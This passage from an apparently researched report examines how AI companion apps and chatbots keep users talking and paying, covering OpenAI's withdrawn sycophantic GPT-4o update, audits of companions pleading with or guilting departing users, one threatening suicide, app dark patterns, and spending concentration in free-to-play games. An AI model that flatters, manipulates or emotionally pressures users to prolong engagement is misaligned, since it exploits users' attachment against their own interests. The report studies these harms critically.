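Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in its A/B test liked it.

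Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that according to four employees, this version stood out in the A/B test partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to keep conversations going. Within days of the release, many users complained about the flattery, which shows that a short test can badly mispredict what people will think of a model.

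Consumers used ChatGPT for free or for a flat monthly fee, so OpenAI earned nothing directly from extra messages. The company still released a model that prolonged conversations, because it had trained on approval and then chosen a version that people came back to. This is the best evidence so far that a business without per-message pricing can end up with such a model. It also fits the theory that subscription businesses care about retention, which OpenAI continued to do afterwards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

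### How payment might differ from approval

No published laboratory experiment from 2026 appears to train a chatbot directly on conversation length, retention or users' spending. The closest is *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining agents that included fine-tuning and found strategic deception in simulated deals. It warns that such deception could arise wherever operators train agents to maximise financial gain. Companion operators that charge per message have a different incentive from bargaining agents, because they gain from a longer relationship rather than a better deal.

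User approval and message revenue can reward different behaviour. A user might give a warm goodnight a thumbs-up, but a model trained on message revenue would learn to delay it. Payment might also discourage some lies that earn approval. A customer who believes a false booking confirmation may click thumbs-up at once, then demand a refund a week later.

Training on revenue would also weight users by how much they spend, whereas the experiments count everyone's approval equally. If a few heavy spenders supply much of an app's income, as happens in many free-to-play games, the model would adapt mainly to them. Whether that is worse than training on approval depends on whether the heavy spenders are also the vulnerable users.

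Real conversations suggest what a reward for length might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may lengthen conversations, or people who want long conversations may be more likely to start a romance. In either case, a model rewarded for conversation length could learn to express romantic interest, because training rewards whatever tends to occur in long conversations.

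Rewarding a whole relationship is technically harder than rewarding the next click. When Williams and colleagues extended training to conversations of up to ten turns, it became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns. Chai's label avoids much of this difficulty because it records only whether the user sends a few more messages.

Researchers could test the effect of price by giving simulated users a budget and a bedtime, then training separate copies of one model to maximise message revenue, subscription renewals or user approval. The results would depend on how realistically the simulated users decided when to stop paying, and none of the experiments in this section has compared those decisions with real people's.

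## What companion apps do to keep users talking and paying

Researchers can use simulated users to study what training does to a model, but they have to study real companion apps from outside, by talking to the characters, recording the screens or interviewing customers. None of these methods reveals how an operator trained its model.

### Replies to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a companion instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in about 12% of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share could exceed half in long conversations. Operators can tell from a goodbye that a user is about to leave. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes this as a moment that operators are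 tempted to exploit if their apps earn money from engagement.

To see whether they do, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user. It wrote four messages to a character, which answered each one, and the researchers then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types:

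- The character suggests that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?").
- It hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie it has just taken.
- It pleads that it needs the user.
- It presses the user with questions ("Why? Are you going somewhere?").
- It carries on as if the user had not said goodbye.
- It acts out holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm.

The table gives the results, along with how each app made money at the time.

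| App | Manipulative replies | Advertising | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | yes | yes |
| Talkie | 57% | yes | yes |
| Replika | 31% | no | yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | no | yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | yes | yes |
| Flourish | 0% | no | no |

The overall rate in the latest version of the paper is 37.4%, the average for the five apps other than Flourish. An earlier version gave about 43%, which is the average when Chai is also left out, so the two versions probably averaged different sets of apps.

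None of the 1,200 goodbyes came from departing customers, although the paper's abstract calls them real. The categories of manipulation are also broad. Replies like "You're leaving already?", which many polite hosts say, made up 34% of the manipulative ones. Characters acted out physical restraint in about 5% of all replies from the five apps. Every conversation was new, so the characters behaved this way without any history with the user.

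### What these replies do to users

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers then had them say goodbye and randomly varied Jessie's reply. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app that ended in either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They then rated whether they would consider quitting the app.

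| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing questions | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

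The paper's best-known finding is that manipulation increases messages after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure comes from the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing." It is so large partly because people who received a neutral answer sent only about one message for every four participants.

Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one.

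The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. An app that charges per message would also charge for the second goodbye.

Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, those who do sense it are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity.

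Participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to go on talking. Their stated intention to quit an imaginary app is also weak evidence of what paying customers would do.

Operators seem to gain little directly from manipulative replies to goodbyes. In 100 conversations, perhaps 12 to 23 users say goodbye. At the audit's average rate, four to nine of them get a manipulative reply, and with the observed mix of tactics, each sends roughly 1.3 more messages. At 2 cents a message, those 6 to 11 extra messages are worth 12 to 22 cents. Chai's reward models, by comparison, lengthened conversations by as much as 70%. Manipulative replies therefore matter more as a sign of how a model treats someone who wants to stop than as a source of revenue.

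### Currencies, rewards and cancellation

Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from signing up to cancelling. Dark patterns are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended them to. Two researchers independently annotated recordings of each app before and after payment, then compared their notes.

| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Total | Daily currency reward | Relationship levels |
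|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | yes | yes |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | yes | yes |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | no | no |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | yes | yes |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | no | no |

A typical skewed choice was a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X for declining. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The totals don't reliably show which app is worst, because apps with more screens have more places for dark patterns, and trivial cases count as much as serious ones.

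The in-app currencies in all five apps make spending hard to follow, partly because coins can be sold in bundles that don't match the prices. Suppose an app sells coins in hundreds and charges 30 for a picture. After three pictures the user has ten coins left, which are useless unless they buy more. Rauh and colleagues call this "loose change" and see it as a reason for users to stay. Free coins make spending even harder to follow, because someone who earned some of their coins and bought the rest cannot easily tell what a picture cost them.

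Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on its subscription screen, so users are likely to see the subscription offer whenever they collect it. Linky also has slot-machine games and, like Talkie, a gacha with cards of varying rarity. Linky and Paradot give users currency for turning on notifications, and Linky then sent dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive.

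The apps use their characters to encourage spending. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion responds happily when the user buys something for it. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade when they try to view those memories. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, users can raise the "level" of a relationship, which unlocks features such as greater intimacy.

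Much of this effort goes into selling subscriptions. The annotators marked 15 dark patterns on subscription pages and 20 in advertisements for subscriptions elsewhere in the apps. A flat fee doesn't remove the motive to use dark patterns, because operators still have to persuade users to pay it.

The researchers also told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character mildly tried to make the user feel guilty, then walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character looking blank. Economic theory predicts that subscription businesses will apply pressure when users try to cancel, and Nomi, which has no games, levels or shop, fits the prediction best. With only one message per app, though, this could be chance.

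Customers seem to mind bugs and poor performance more than dark patterns. Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps and read the 20 that best matched each kind of problem. On average, about 14 of the 20 reviews matched to bugs or poor performance did complain of them, compared with about six of 20 for each of the two main kinds of dark pattern. Users may not notice dark patterns, or may describe them in words the search missed.

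### Relationships that last for months

Both audits studied new users. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years. Thirteen participants also kept a diary for the study and copied parts of their chat logs into it.

Coaxing was the most common behaviour. Companions ended nearly every message with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural stopping point. When one man told his companion that her words had cheered him up, she asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief".

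Companions also asked users for care. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who used ByteDance's app Maoxiang said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not believe her answer. In the worst case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

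One participant described this kind of drama on an app called BIMOBIMO, which gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and she had to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, "and then you have to pay for more." This is the clearest report of a companion's behaviour leading a user to a message charge. However, people send a lot of messages when they argue anyway, and her account does not show that the operator arranged the arguments or that they became more common as the limit approached.

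Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that get people to act in the product's interest instead of their own by exploiting their impulse to build and look after relationships. A count of buttons and pop-ups would miss these designs. A user who reassures a companion that acts anxious is doing what a considerate partner would do, not misreading a price or overlooking a close button. If the app charges per message, she also pays for each reassuring message she sends.

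The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and RedNote, and approached some people who had already posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which parts of their logs to share, and people remember dramatic episodes more easily than uneventful ones.

### Benefit, harm and compulsive use

Many of the same people valued their companions. The Maoxiang user said hers had stopped her feeling lonely on a trip, and others felt understood or supported. De Freitas and several co-authors concluded from earlier experiments that AI companions reduce loneliness. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026). It found that for some groups a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people, which could easily happen even while the companion made them less lonely.

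The most detailed evidence on attachment over time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot had five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm, made by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1. This technique, called a steering vector, changes a model's manner more reliably than written instructions do. The researchers randomly assigned both the version people used and whether they discussed personal matters or British politics.

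In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the same sessions, participants became increasingly sad when their conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Participants who had talked to a warm version were also more interested in having an AI companion in future.

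Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, which also occurs in addiction. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person would show this pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal matters, it was one additional person for every 11. The pattern is a statistical profile built from ratings, and a person who fits it may have no problem.

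The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the personal ones made no difference.

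The trial's participants used the chatbot for at most 50 minutes a week, less than Talkie and Xingye users average in a day. The trial therefore cannot rule out harm from heavier use, or harm to unusually vulnerable people. Because the researchers scheduled the sessions, it also cannot show whether growing attachment would have led people to talk longer or pay more.

An operator running a short A/B test would see the early appeal of a warm model but miss most of the decline found in the trial. Attachment and engagement were highest with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off, so an operator that optimised carefully would stop well short of constant declarations of love.

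Evidence on compulsive use is thinner. Shen and colleagues (2026), cited by Rauh and colleagues, studied extreme users and distinguished three types of chatbot addiction. Two of them, escapist role-play and the "pseudosocial companion", match what companion apps sell. Studies of extreme cases can show that compulsive use exists, but not how common it is.

Individual cases are also hard to classify. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to leave the app Kindroid but went back because his companions' moving faces seemed so alive. That looks like compulsion, but he also said that talking to a companion helped his mental health and that the $40 he paid was worth it.

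### Whether metered apps behave worse

None of the apps in the two audits charges only by the message. The available comparisons are between apps that mix pricing methods, so nobody can yet compare a per-message companion with a flat-fee one.

In the goodbye audit, an average of 43% of replies were manipulative in the three apps with advertising, compared with 29% in the two without it. That would fit the theory that advertising rewards extra messages, but Chai, which carries advertising, had the lowest rate of the five. Talkie, which had one of the highest rates, sells credits, but it and Xingye earn far more from advertising.

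The audit by Rauh and colleagues cannot isolate the effects of pricing because all five apps use the same mixed pricing model. Replika had the most dark patterns and Nomi the fewest, but the difference was only 13, and Replika's interface has much more in it.

Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their romance with a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). The companion that said it worried about being abandoned once its user's life improved was running on ChatGPT, and the one that asked about "a soft warmth" was running on Grok. Per-message pricing was not behind the ChatGPT companion's pleading, or behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

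Flourish, the one app that never manipulated a departing user, had no advertising or paid extras. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider more than profit, and it is presented as an aid to wellbeing. Its finances, its purpose or the kind of character it offers could explain why it didn't manipulate departing users.

Together, the audits give no sign that charging by the message makes a companion behave worse than advertising or subscriptions do. The BIMOBIMO user's account is the main reason to investigate further. Researchers could test her suspicion fairly cheaply by opening many accounts on one app with a message allowance. They would say goodbye with five messages left, with none left and with an unlimited subscription, then compare the replies. If the character presses users hardest to stay just before the limit, it would be hard to rule out pricing as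 the cause.

### Trained, prompted or inherited

A companion that begs its user to stay may have learned this from training that rewarded long conversations. The operator, or the user who created the character, may have written neediness into the prompt, the hidden instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Or the model may have learned it from novels, fan fiction and online role-play, in which lovers usually part dramatically. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

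Fiction clearly contributes to this behaviour. When a character grabs the user's arm, the action appears between asterisks, as in chat-room role-play. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese popular culture whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. The Character.AI companion that threatened suicide was another user's version of a character from a book. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers said goodbye to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinging may have been part of the role. Fiction is a weaker explanation for Replika, which gives each user a single companion and presents it as a caring friend, yet manipulated 31% of departing users.

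The mix of tactics is evidence that operators do not deliberately train companions to maximise messages after a goodbye. Training for that goal should favour the hint, which produced by far the most messages and did not make people want to quit. But hints made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies, and pleading was more common even though it gained the fewest messages and put many people off. Companions that had learned from romantic fiction might well produce this mix. However, the experiments used strangers, and someone who has been attached to a companion for a year may find its pleading much harder to ignore, which weakens the argument.

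Chai is a second case that doesn't fit the training explanation well. It trains its models to make sessions less likely to end, yet its characters were the least manipulative of the five when a user was leaving. Perhaps its training lengthens conversations by making them more interesting. The researchers may also have tested different models from the ones customers use, since they reached Chai through its programming interface instead of the app.

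Training on approval probably explains some of the general warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that developers rely too heavily on ratings of single conversations, where friendliness appeals most. This would affect companion apps even if their operators did no engagement training themselves, because many of the apps are built on a general model trained by another company.

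A model can also inherit clinging from fiction and then keep it because the clingier versions win the operator's A/B tests. Researchers could check whether the operator's training added to the habit by giving the original model and the operator's version the same character and conversations. If both cling equally, the training did not add the habit. Where an operator builds on a model with public weights, as Chai now does with DeepSeek V4 Pro, outsiders can already run the original, but they would need the operator's prompt for a fair comparison.

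## Who pays: studies of heavy spenders in free-to-play games

A model trained on revenue would adapt mainly to the users who spend most, so it matters who they are. No companion operator appears to have published how spending is distributed among its users. The closest evidence comes from free-to-play games, which also sell virtual currency to an audience that mostly pays nothing.

### How a free game makes money

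A free-to-play game is free to download and makes money from in-game purchases, such as costumes, stronger characters or a way to skip a wait. Many games sell loot boxes, whose random contents are hidden until the player opens them. Mobile games, which mostly rely on in-game purchases, brought in more than 55% of the games industry's $188.8 billion revenue in 2025, according to *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026).

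*What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) describes a typical example, a Japanese puzzle game that ran from 2015 to 2019. Players worked through 173 increasingly difficult stages with the help of characters, and loot boxes were the quickest way to get good ones. A loot box normally cost five coins. Players could earn coins by clearing stages or buy them, often at $8.10 for 12, so a box cost about $3.40. Players earned 93% of their coins through play, but the boxes they paid for supplied 96% of the company's in-game revenue.

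This way of selling tends to concentrate revenue. A game sold for $40 earns the same amount from every buyer, while a free game earns nothing from most players and often sets no limit on what the others can spend. Games companies also look for their biggest customers, whom the industry calls "whales". *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models* (2018) lists detecting whales as early as possible among its main aims. It ranks players by their spending in a month and defines whales as the top spenders who together supply half of the revenue. This definition is relative to each game's revenue, so a game whose biggest customers spend $20 still has whales.

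### What players report in surveys

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 adult gamers recruited through Reddit. They used a standard questionnaire to measure problem gambling, which is gambling so extreme that it damages a person's family, personal or working life. Problem gamblers typically spent $20 to $40 a month on loot boxes, compared with $1 to $10 for people with no gambling problems. The severity of gambling problems accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. This suggests that the link has more to do with random prizes than with a general willingness to spend.

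Other surveys have found a smaller difference between the two kinds of purchase. *The role of microtransactions in Internet Gaming Disorder and Gambling Disorder*, a systematic review, lists correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 between loot box spending and gambling disorder. In the one reviewed study that measured both kinds of purchase, the correlation was 0.24 for loot boxes and 0.16 for in-game purchases in general.

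In 2021, researchers pooled open survey data on 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5%, who spent more than $100 a month, supplied half of the revenue. Loot box spending had a correlation of 0.34 with problem gambling. Among the 5,933 buyers who reported their earnings, its correlation with earnings was only 0.02, so the heavy spenders were not simply the highest earners. The correlation with problem gambling still leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in spending ranks unexplained, and it does not show what share of the revenue came from problem gamblers.

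In Meschik's survey of students aged 10 to 19 at schools across Austria, 818 of the 2,308 in the final sample had spent money in games during the previous year.

| Group | Share of paying students | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders (€400 to €12,000 a year) | 10.4% | 61.4% |
| Probable gaming disorder | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Probable gambling disorder | 3.9% | 14.7% |

The two groups together accounted for only a quarter of the spending, even if no student had both disorders. Heavy spenders were more than three times as likely as other paying students to show signs of gaming disorder (14.1% against 4.2%), but most did not. The gambling figure is uncertain because it is based on only 32 students, who spent about €20,400 between them. If they included the student who reported spending €12,000, that student accounted for more than half of the group's spending.

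In *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority* (Dolan, 2026), Meschik says that spending in the sample was more concentrated than the usual rule of thumb, in which 20% of customers supply 80% of revenue. But among students who paid anything, spending was close to that rule, with the fifth who spent at least €200 supplying between 73% and 85% of the total.

Meschik and colleagues' paper compares in-game spending with gambling using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone spends the same and approaches 1 when one person spends everything. It gives 0.854 for in-game spending and 0.879 for gambling in Germany. But the paper's spending bands for paying students allow a coefficient of at most about 0.8, so the 0.854 figure probably includes players who spent nothing, which weakens the comparison.

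### What purchase records show

Surveys depend on memory, and Meschik and colleagues cite research in which gamblers understated their spending, and those who spent more made larger errors. Purchase records avoid this problem. *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023) analysed $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players of 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. It found four patterns, three of them named after the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule. The last column of the table comes from *Mobile Game Monetization*, an online summary of the same study.

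| Pattern | How spending is distributed | Average spending of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everyone who pays spends about the same | $19 |
| Sub-Pareto | More evenly than 80/20 | $138 |
| Quasi-Pareto | About 80% comes from 20% of spenders | $660 |
| Hyper-Pareto | About 38% comes from 1% of spenders | $1,700 |

Just under 12% of the games were hyper-Pareto, so few fit the popular picture of a game that depends on a small number of heavy spenders. Most of the money still went to games with quite unequal spending. Uniform and sub-Pareto games had nearly half of the players but took less than a tenth of all spending.

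The more a game relied on its top 1% of spenders, the more they tended to spend, and simulated casinos ranked highest. In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each. The records contain no information about the players, so they cannot show whether these spenders were rich, unwell or both.

Amano and Simonov had records of everything 2.5 million players did in the Japanese puzzle game. 1.5% of players supplied 90% of the revenue but took only 10.6% of all actions in the game, so spending was far more concentrated than play. The word "whale" can exaggerate what most of these players spent. At the game's coin prices, they paid an average of roughly $190 to $380 each over the game's life, although the largest buyer must have spent about $30,000 or more.

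To learn why people bought loot boxes, the researchers used the randomness of the prizes, which could give similar players very different characters. Ordinary players who drew a useful character became much more likely to play the next stage, as expected if they wanted boxes to help them win. Heavy spenders who already had good characters hardly responded. Boxes also became much less useful for winning as the game went on. Early on, one or two boxes raised a player's chance of winning a stage by a percentage point. Near the end it took 50 or 60, yet players kept opening them at about the same rate.

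From these patterns, Amano and Simonov estimate that heavy spenders got 97% of a loot box's value from opening it, while ordinary players got almost 90% from the help it gave them in the game. The value of opening a box is whatever the prize's usefulness cannot explain, so it could include excitement, habit, the pleasure of collecting or an urge the player would prefer not to have. Ibnat (2024), discussing the paper in *In-Game Lotteries Discussion*, asks whether economists should count all of this value as a benefit, since some of it may come from self-control problems.

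### Whether heavy spenders are content

Many people spend $100 a month on a hobby without harm. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022) surveyed 2,728 people who played games with loot boxes and found that spending on loot boxes was associated with problem gambling but not with mental wellbeing. The wellbeing result fits the view that heavy spenders are mostly enthusiasts who can afford what they buy.

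Because the same sum can be trivial for one person and ruinous for another, Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, reanalysed the data using each person's loot box spending as a share of their disposable income. Someone who spent all of their disposable income on loot boxes had about twice the risk of extreme distress of someone who spent none, though only 1.4% of people spent even half. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for problem gambling, and a Chinese dataset showed no link. It therefore remains uncertain whether unaffordable spending is associated with distress, and neither dataset can show which causes the other.

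Even without a link between income and heavy spending, some heavy spenders may be unable to afford their purchases. In the Austrian survey, their families were about as well off as those of other paying students. They spent an average of €1,005 a year, or €84 a month, while half of the paying students had €50 a month or less to spend. Some heavy spenders may have had far more than that, but a student with typical pocket money could not spend this much without savings, gifts or a parent's card.

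Very few studies combine records of spending with measures of wellbeing. Petrovskaya and Zendle (2023), in *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players*, asked 295 people who played games known for pushing purchases to send screenshots of their phones' records of time and money spent. The researchers expected more time or spending to go with worse wellbeing among people with problems such as low self-esteem or stress at work, but found no such pattern. The mobile players' wellbeing was also no worse than that of 72 people who played desktop and console games. This is reassuring about ordinary players, but few people in the sample spent anything, so the study offers little evidence about heavy spenders.

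Researchers have also asked people whether they spent more than they meant to. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), 20% of the participants asked about their loot box spending said they had at some point spent more than planned, and gambling behaviour predicted who said so. Drummond and colleagues also cite a finding that people who spend more on loot boxes regret their purchases more. Both results fit economic theory's prediction that a firm earns most from customers who misjudge their future spending. Neither properly tests that prediction, because one small purchase could count as overspending and nobody compared players' forecasts with their bills.

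It is also unclear whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* followed players of Heroes of the Storm before and after the game removed its loot boxes, and found that problem gamblers spent less afterwards. This suggests that the boxes had prompted some of their spending, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, spending on loot boxes predicted later gambling better than spending on items with known contents did, but standard statistical tests gave this result mixed support.

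However, *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents*, a recent survey of 343 people, found no link between loot box use and gambling symptoms, although only 74 of them had opened a loot box in the past year. Among adults who already gamble, *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) reports a risk comparable to that of casino table games.

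Whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them matters for deciding if loot boxes do harm, but much less for an operator's incentives. If people with gambling problems spend more, a system trained on revenue will give extra weight to whatever they respond to, even if the product did not cause their problem.

### What concentration does to a training decision

Suppose an operator charges by the message, and 5% of its users supply half of the revenue, as in the pooled loot box surveys. It tests a new model that raises those users' messages by 20% and cuts everyone else's by 10%. If heavy spenders supply a share s of revenue, their messages change by g and other users' messages change by h, then

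change in revenue = s × g + (1 − s) × h.

Suppose 5% of users provide half of an operator's per-message revenue. If a new model leads them to send 20% more messages and everyone else to send 10% fewer, revenue rises by 0.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 10% = 5%. An operator that judges models by revenue would keep the new one, although 95% of its users talk less.

Under a flat subscription, each subscriber pays the same, so revenue depends only on how many people subscribe. If the new model raised the number of heavy users who subscribe by 20% and cut the number of other subscribers by 10%, revenue would fall by 8.5%. The table shows the effect of the same two changes under the spending patterns found in games.

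| Spending pattern | Heavy spenders' share of customers | Their share of revenue | Revenue change, existing pattern | Revenue change, equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loot box surveys | 5% | 50% | +5.0% | −8.5% |
| Austrian students | 10.4% | 61.4% | +8.4% | −6.9% |
| Quasi-Pareto games | 20% | 80% | +14.0% | −4.0% |
| Hyper-Pareto games | 1% | 38% | +1.4% | −9.7% |
| Japanese puzzle game (all players) | 1.5% | 90% | +17.0% | −9.6% |

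In every pattern, revenue rises when customers pay unequal amounts and falls when they pay the same amount. The gain is small in hyper-Pareto games because spenders outside the top 1% still supply 62% of the revenue. In these games, the operator would reject the model if those spenders cut their messages by just over 12%.

Real operators have reasons to care about users who pay little, since these users may see advertisements, recommend the app or start paying later. Amano and Simonov simulated a harder version of the puzzle game and found that it would make more money from heavy spenders but lose much of the other players' engagement. They estimated that the company's existing design already balanced revenue from heavy spenders against other players' engagement well.

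Concentrated revenue also makes experiments unreliable. Chai tests each model on about 5,000 users, so the top 1% would be only 50 people. If one version happened to be assigned a few more of the biggest spenders, it could win a revenue test by chance. An operator could reduce this noise by ignoring extreme values, as Chai did with its longest conversations. That would also limit how much the heaviest users influence the choice of model.

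An operator may not have to accept losses among its other users. In laboratory experiments, chatbots learned to treat vulnerable users differently from others, and a model trained on revenue might do the same with heavy spenders. If it got heavy spenders to send 20% more messages and other users' messaging stayed the same, revenue would rise by 10%. Most users would notice nothing, so the change would not show up in their reviews or average use.

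### How far this applies to companion apps

The calculation applies to any operator that compares models by revenue and gets much of that revenue from a few customers. Whether companion apps have such customers is uncertain, and per-message pricing alone would probably concentrate revenue less than loot boxes do. At two messages a minute and 2 cents each, someone who chats for four hours every day would pay about $290 a month. A player of the Japanese game could spend about $34 on eleven loot boxes at once, then buy more. If that game had charged for each action instead, the 1.5% who supplied 90% of its revenue would have supplied about 11%. Companion apps that also sell gifts or gacha draws are closer to games, because their users can spend money without chatting.

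The published figures on companion use describe conversations rather than users, so the very long conversations in Chai's data may have come from a few devoted users or from many who occasionally talked for hours. The figures also include free users' messages, so they do not show how payments were distributed.

MiniMax's accounts do not give a distribution either, but their totals show roughly how much heavy spenders could have contributed. In the first nine months of 2025, 1.39 million paying users of Talkie and Xingye spent $7.56 million on subscriptions and top-ups. If 5% of those users had spent half of that, each would have paid about $54, or $6 a month. Top-ups totalled $0.96 million, enough for only about 565 people to spend $1,700 each, the average for the top 1% in hyper-Pareto games. The two apps may have some very heavy spenders, but too few to resemble the most concentrated games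 on a large scale. Smaller apps that depend more on credits could be different.

The link with problem gambling is the finding least likely to apply to companion apps. It is usually stronger for random prizes than for other purchases, and a user who pays for a reply knows roughly what they are buying. The people most at risk from a companion app may be those who are lonely or strongly attached to a character, and the game surveys did not measure that kind of attachment. To find out whether such users pay more, an operator would have to link its billing records to a survey about loneliness, attachment and whether people wanted to spend less.

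## Loot box rules in several countries and how game companies responded

Governments have regulated loot boxes more than other in-game purchases because paying for a random prize resembles gambling. Most of these rules would not affect a companion app that sells ordinary messages. But some date back to 2012, and games companies' responses are a useful guide to what companion operators might do if a regulator restricted credits.

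A games company can comply with a rule, redesign its loot boxes so that the rule no longer applies, or earn money another way, often with a battle pass. A battle pass costs a fixed amount for a season of several weeks, during which the buyer unlocks known rewards by playing. Any of these responses could leave players spending less, more or the same. Researchers have mostly measured compliance, which they can check from outside the company, and have much less evidence on spending.

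| Place | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Paid loot boxes count as illegal gambling (2018) | In force, weakly enforced |
| Netherlands | Regulator penalised Electronic Arts over FIFA packs (2019) | Overturned in 2022; a ban is planned |
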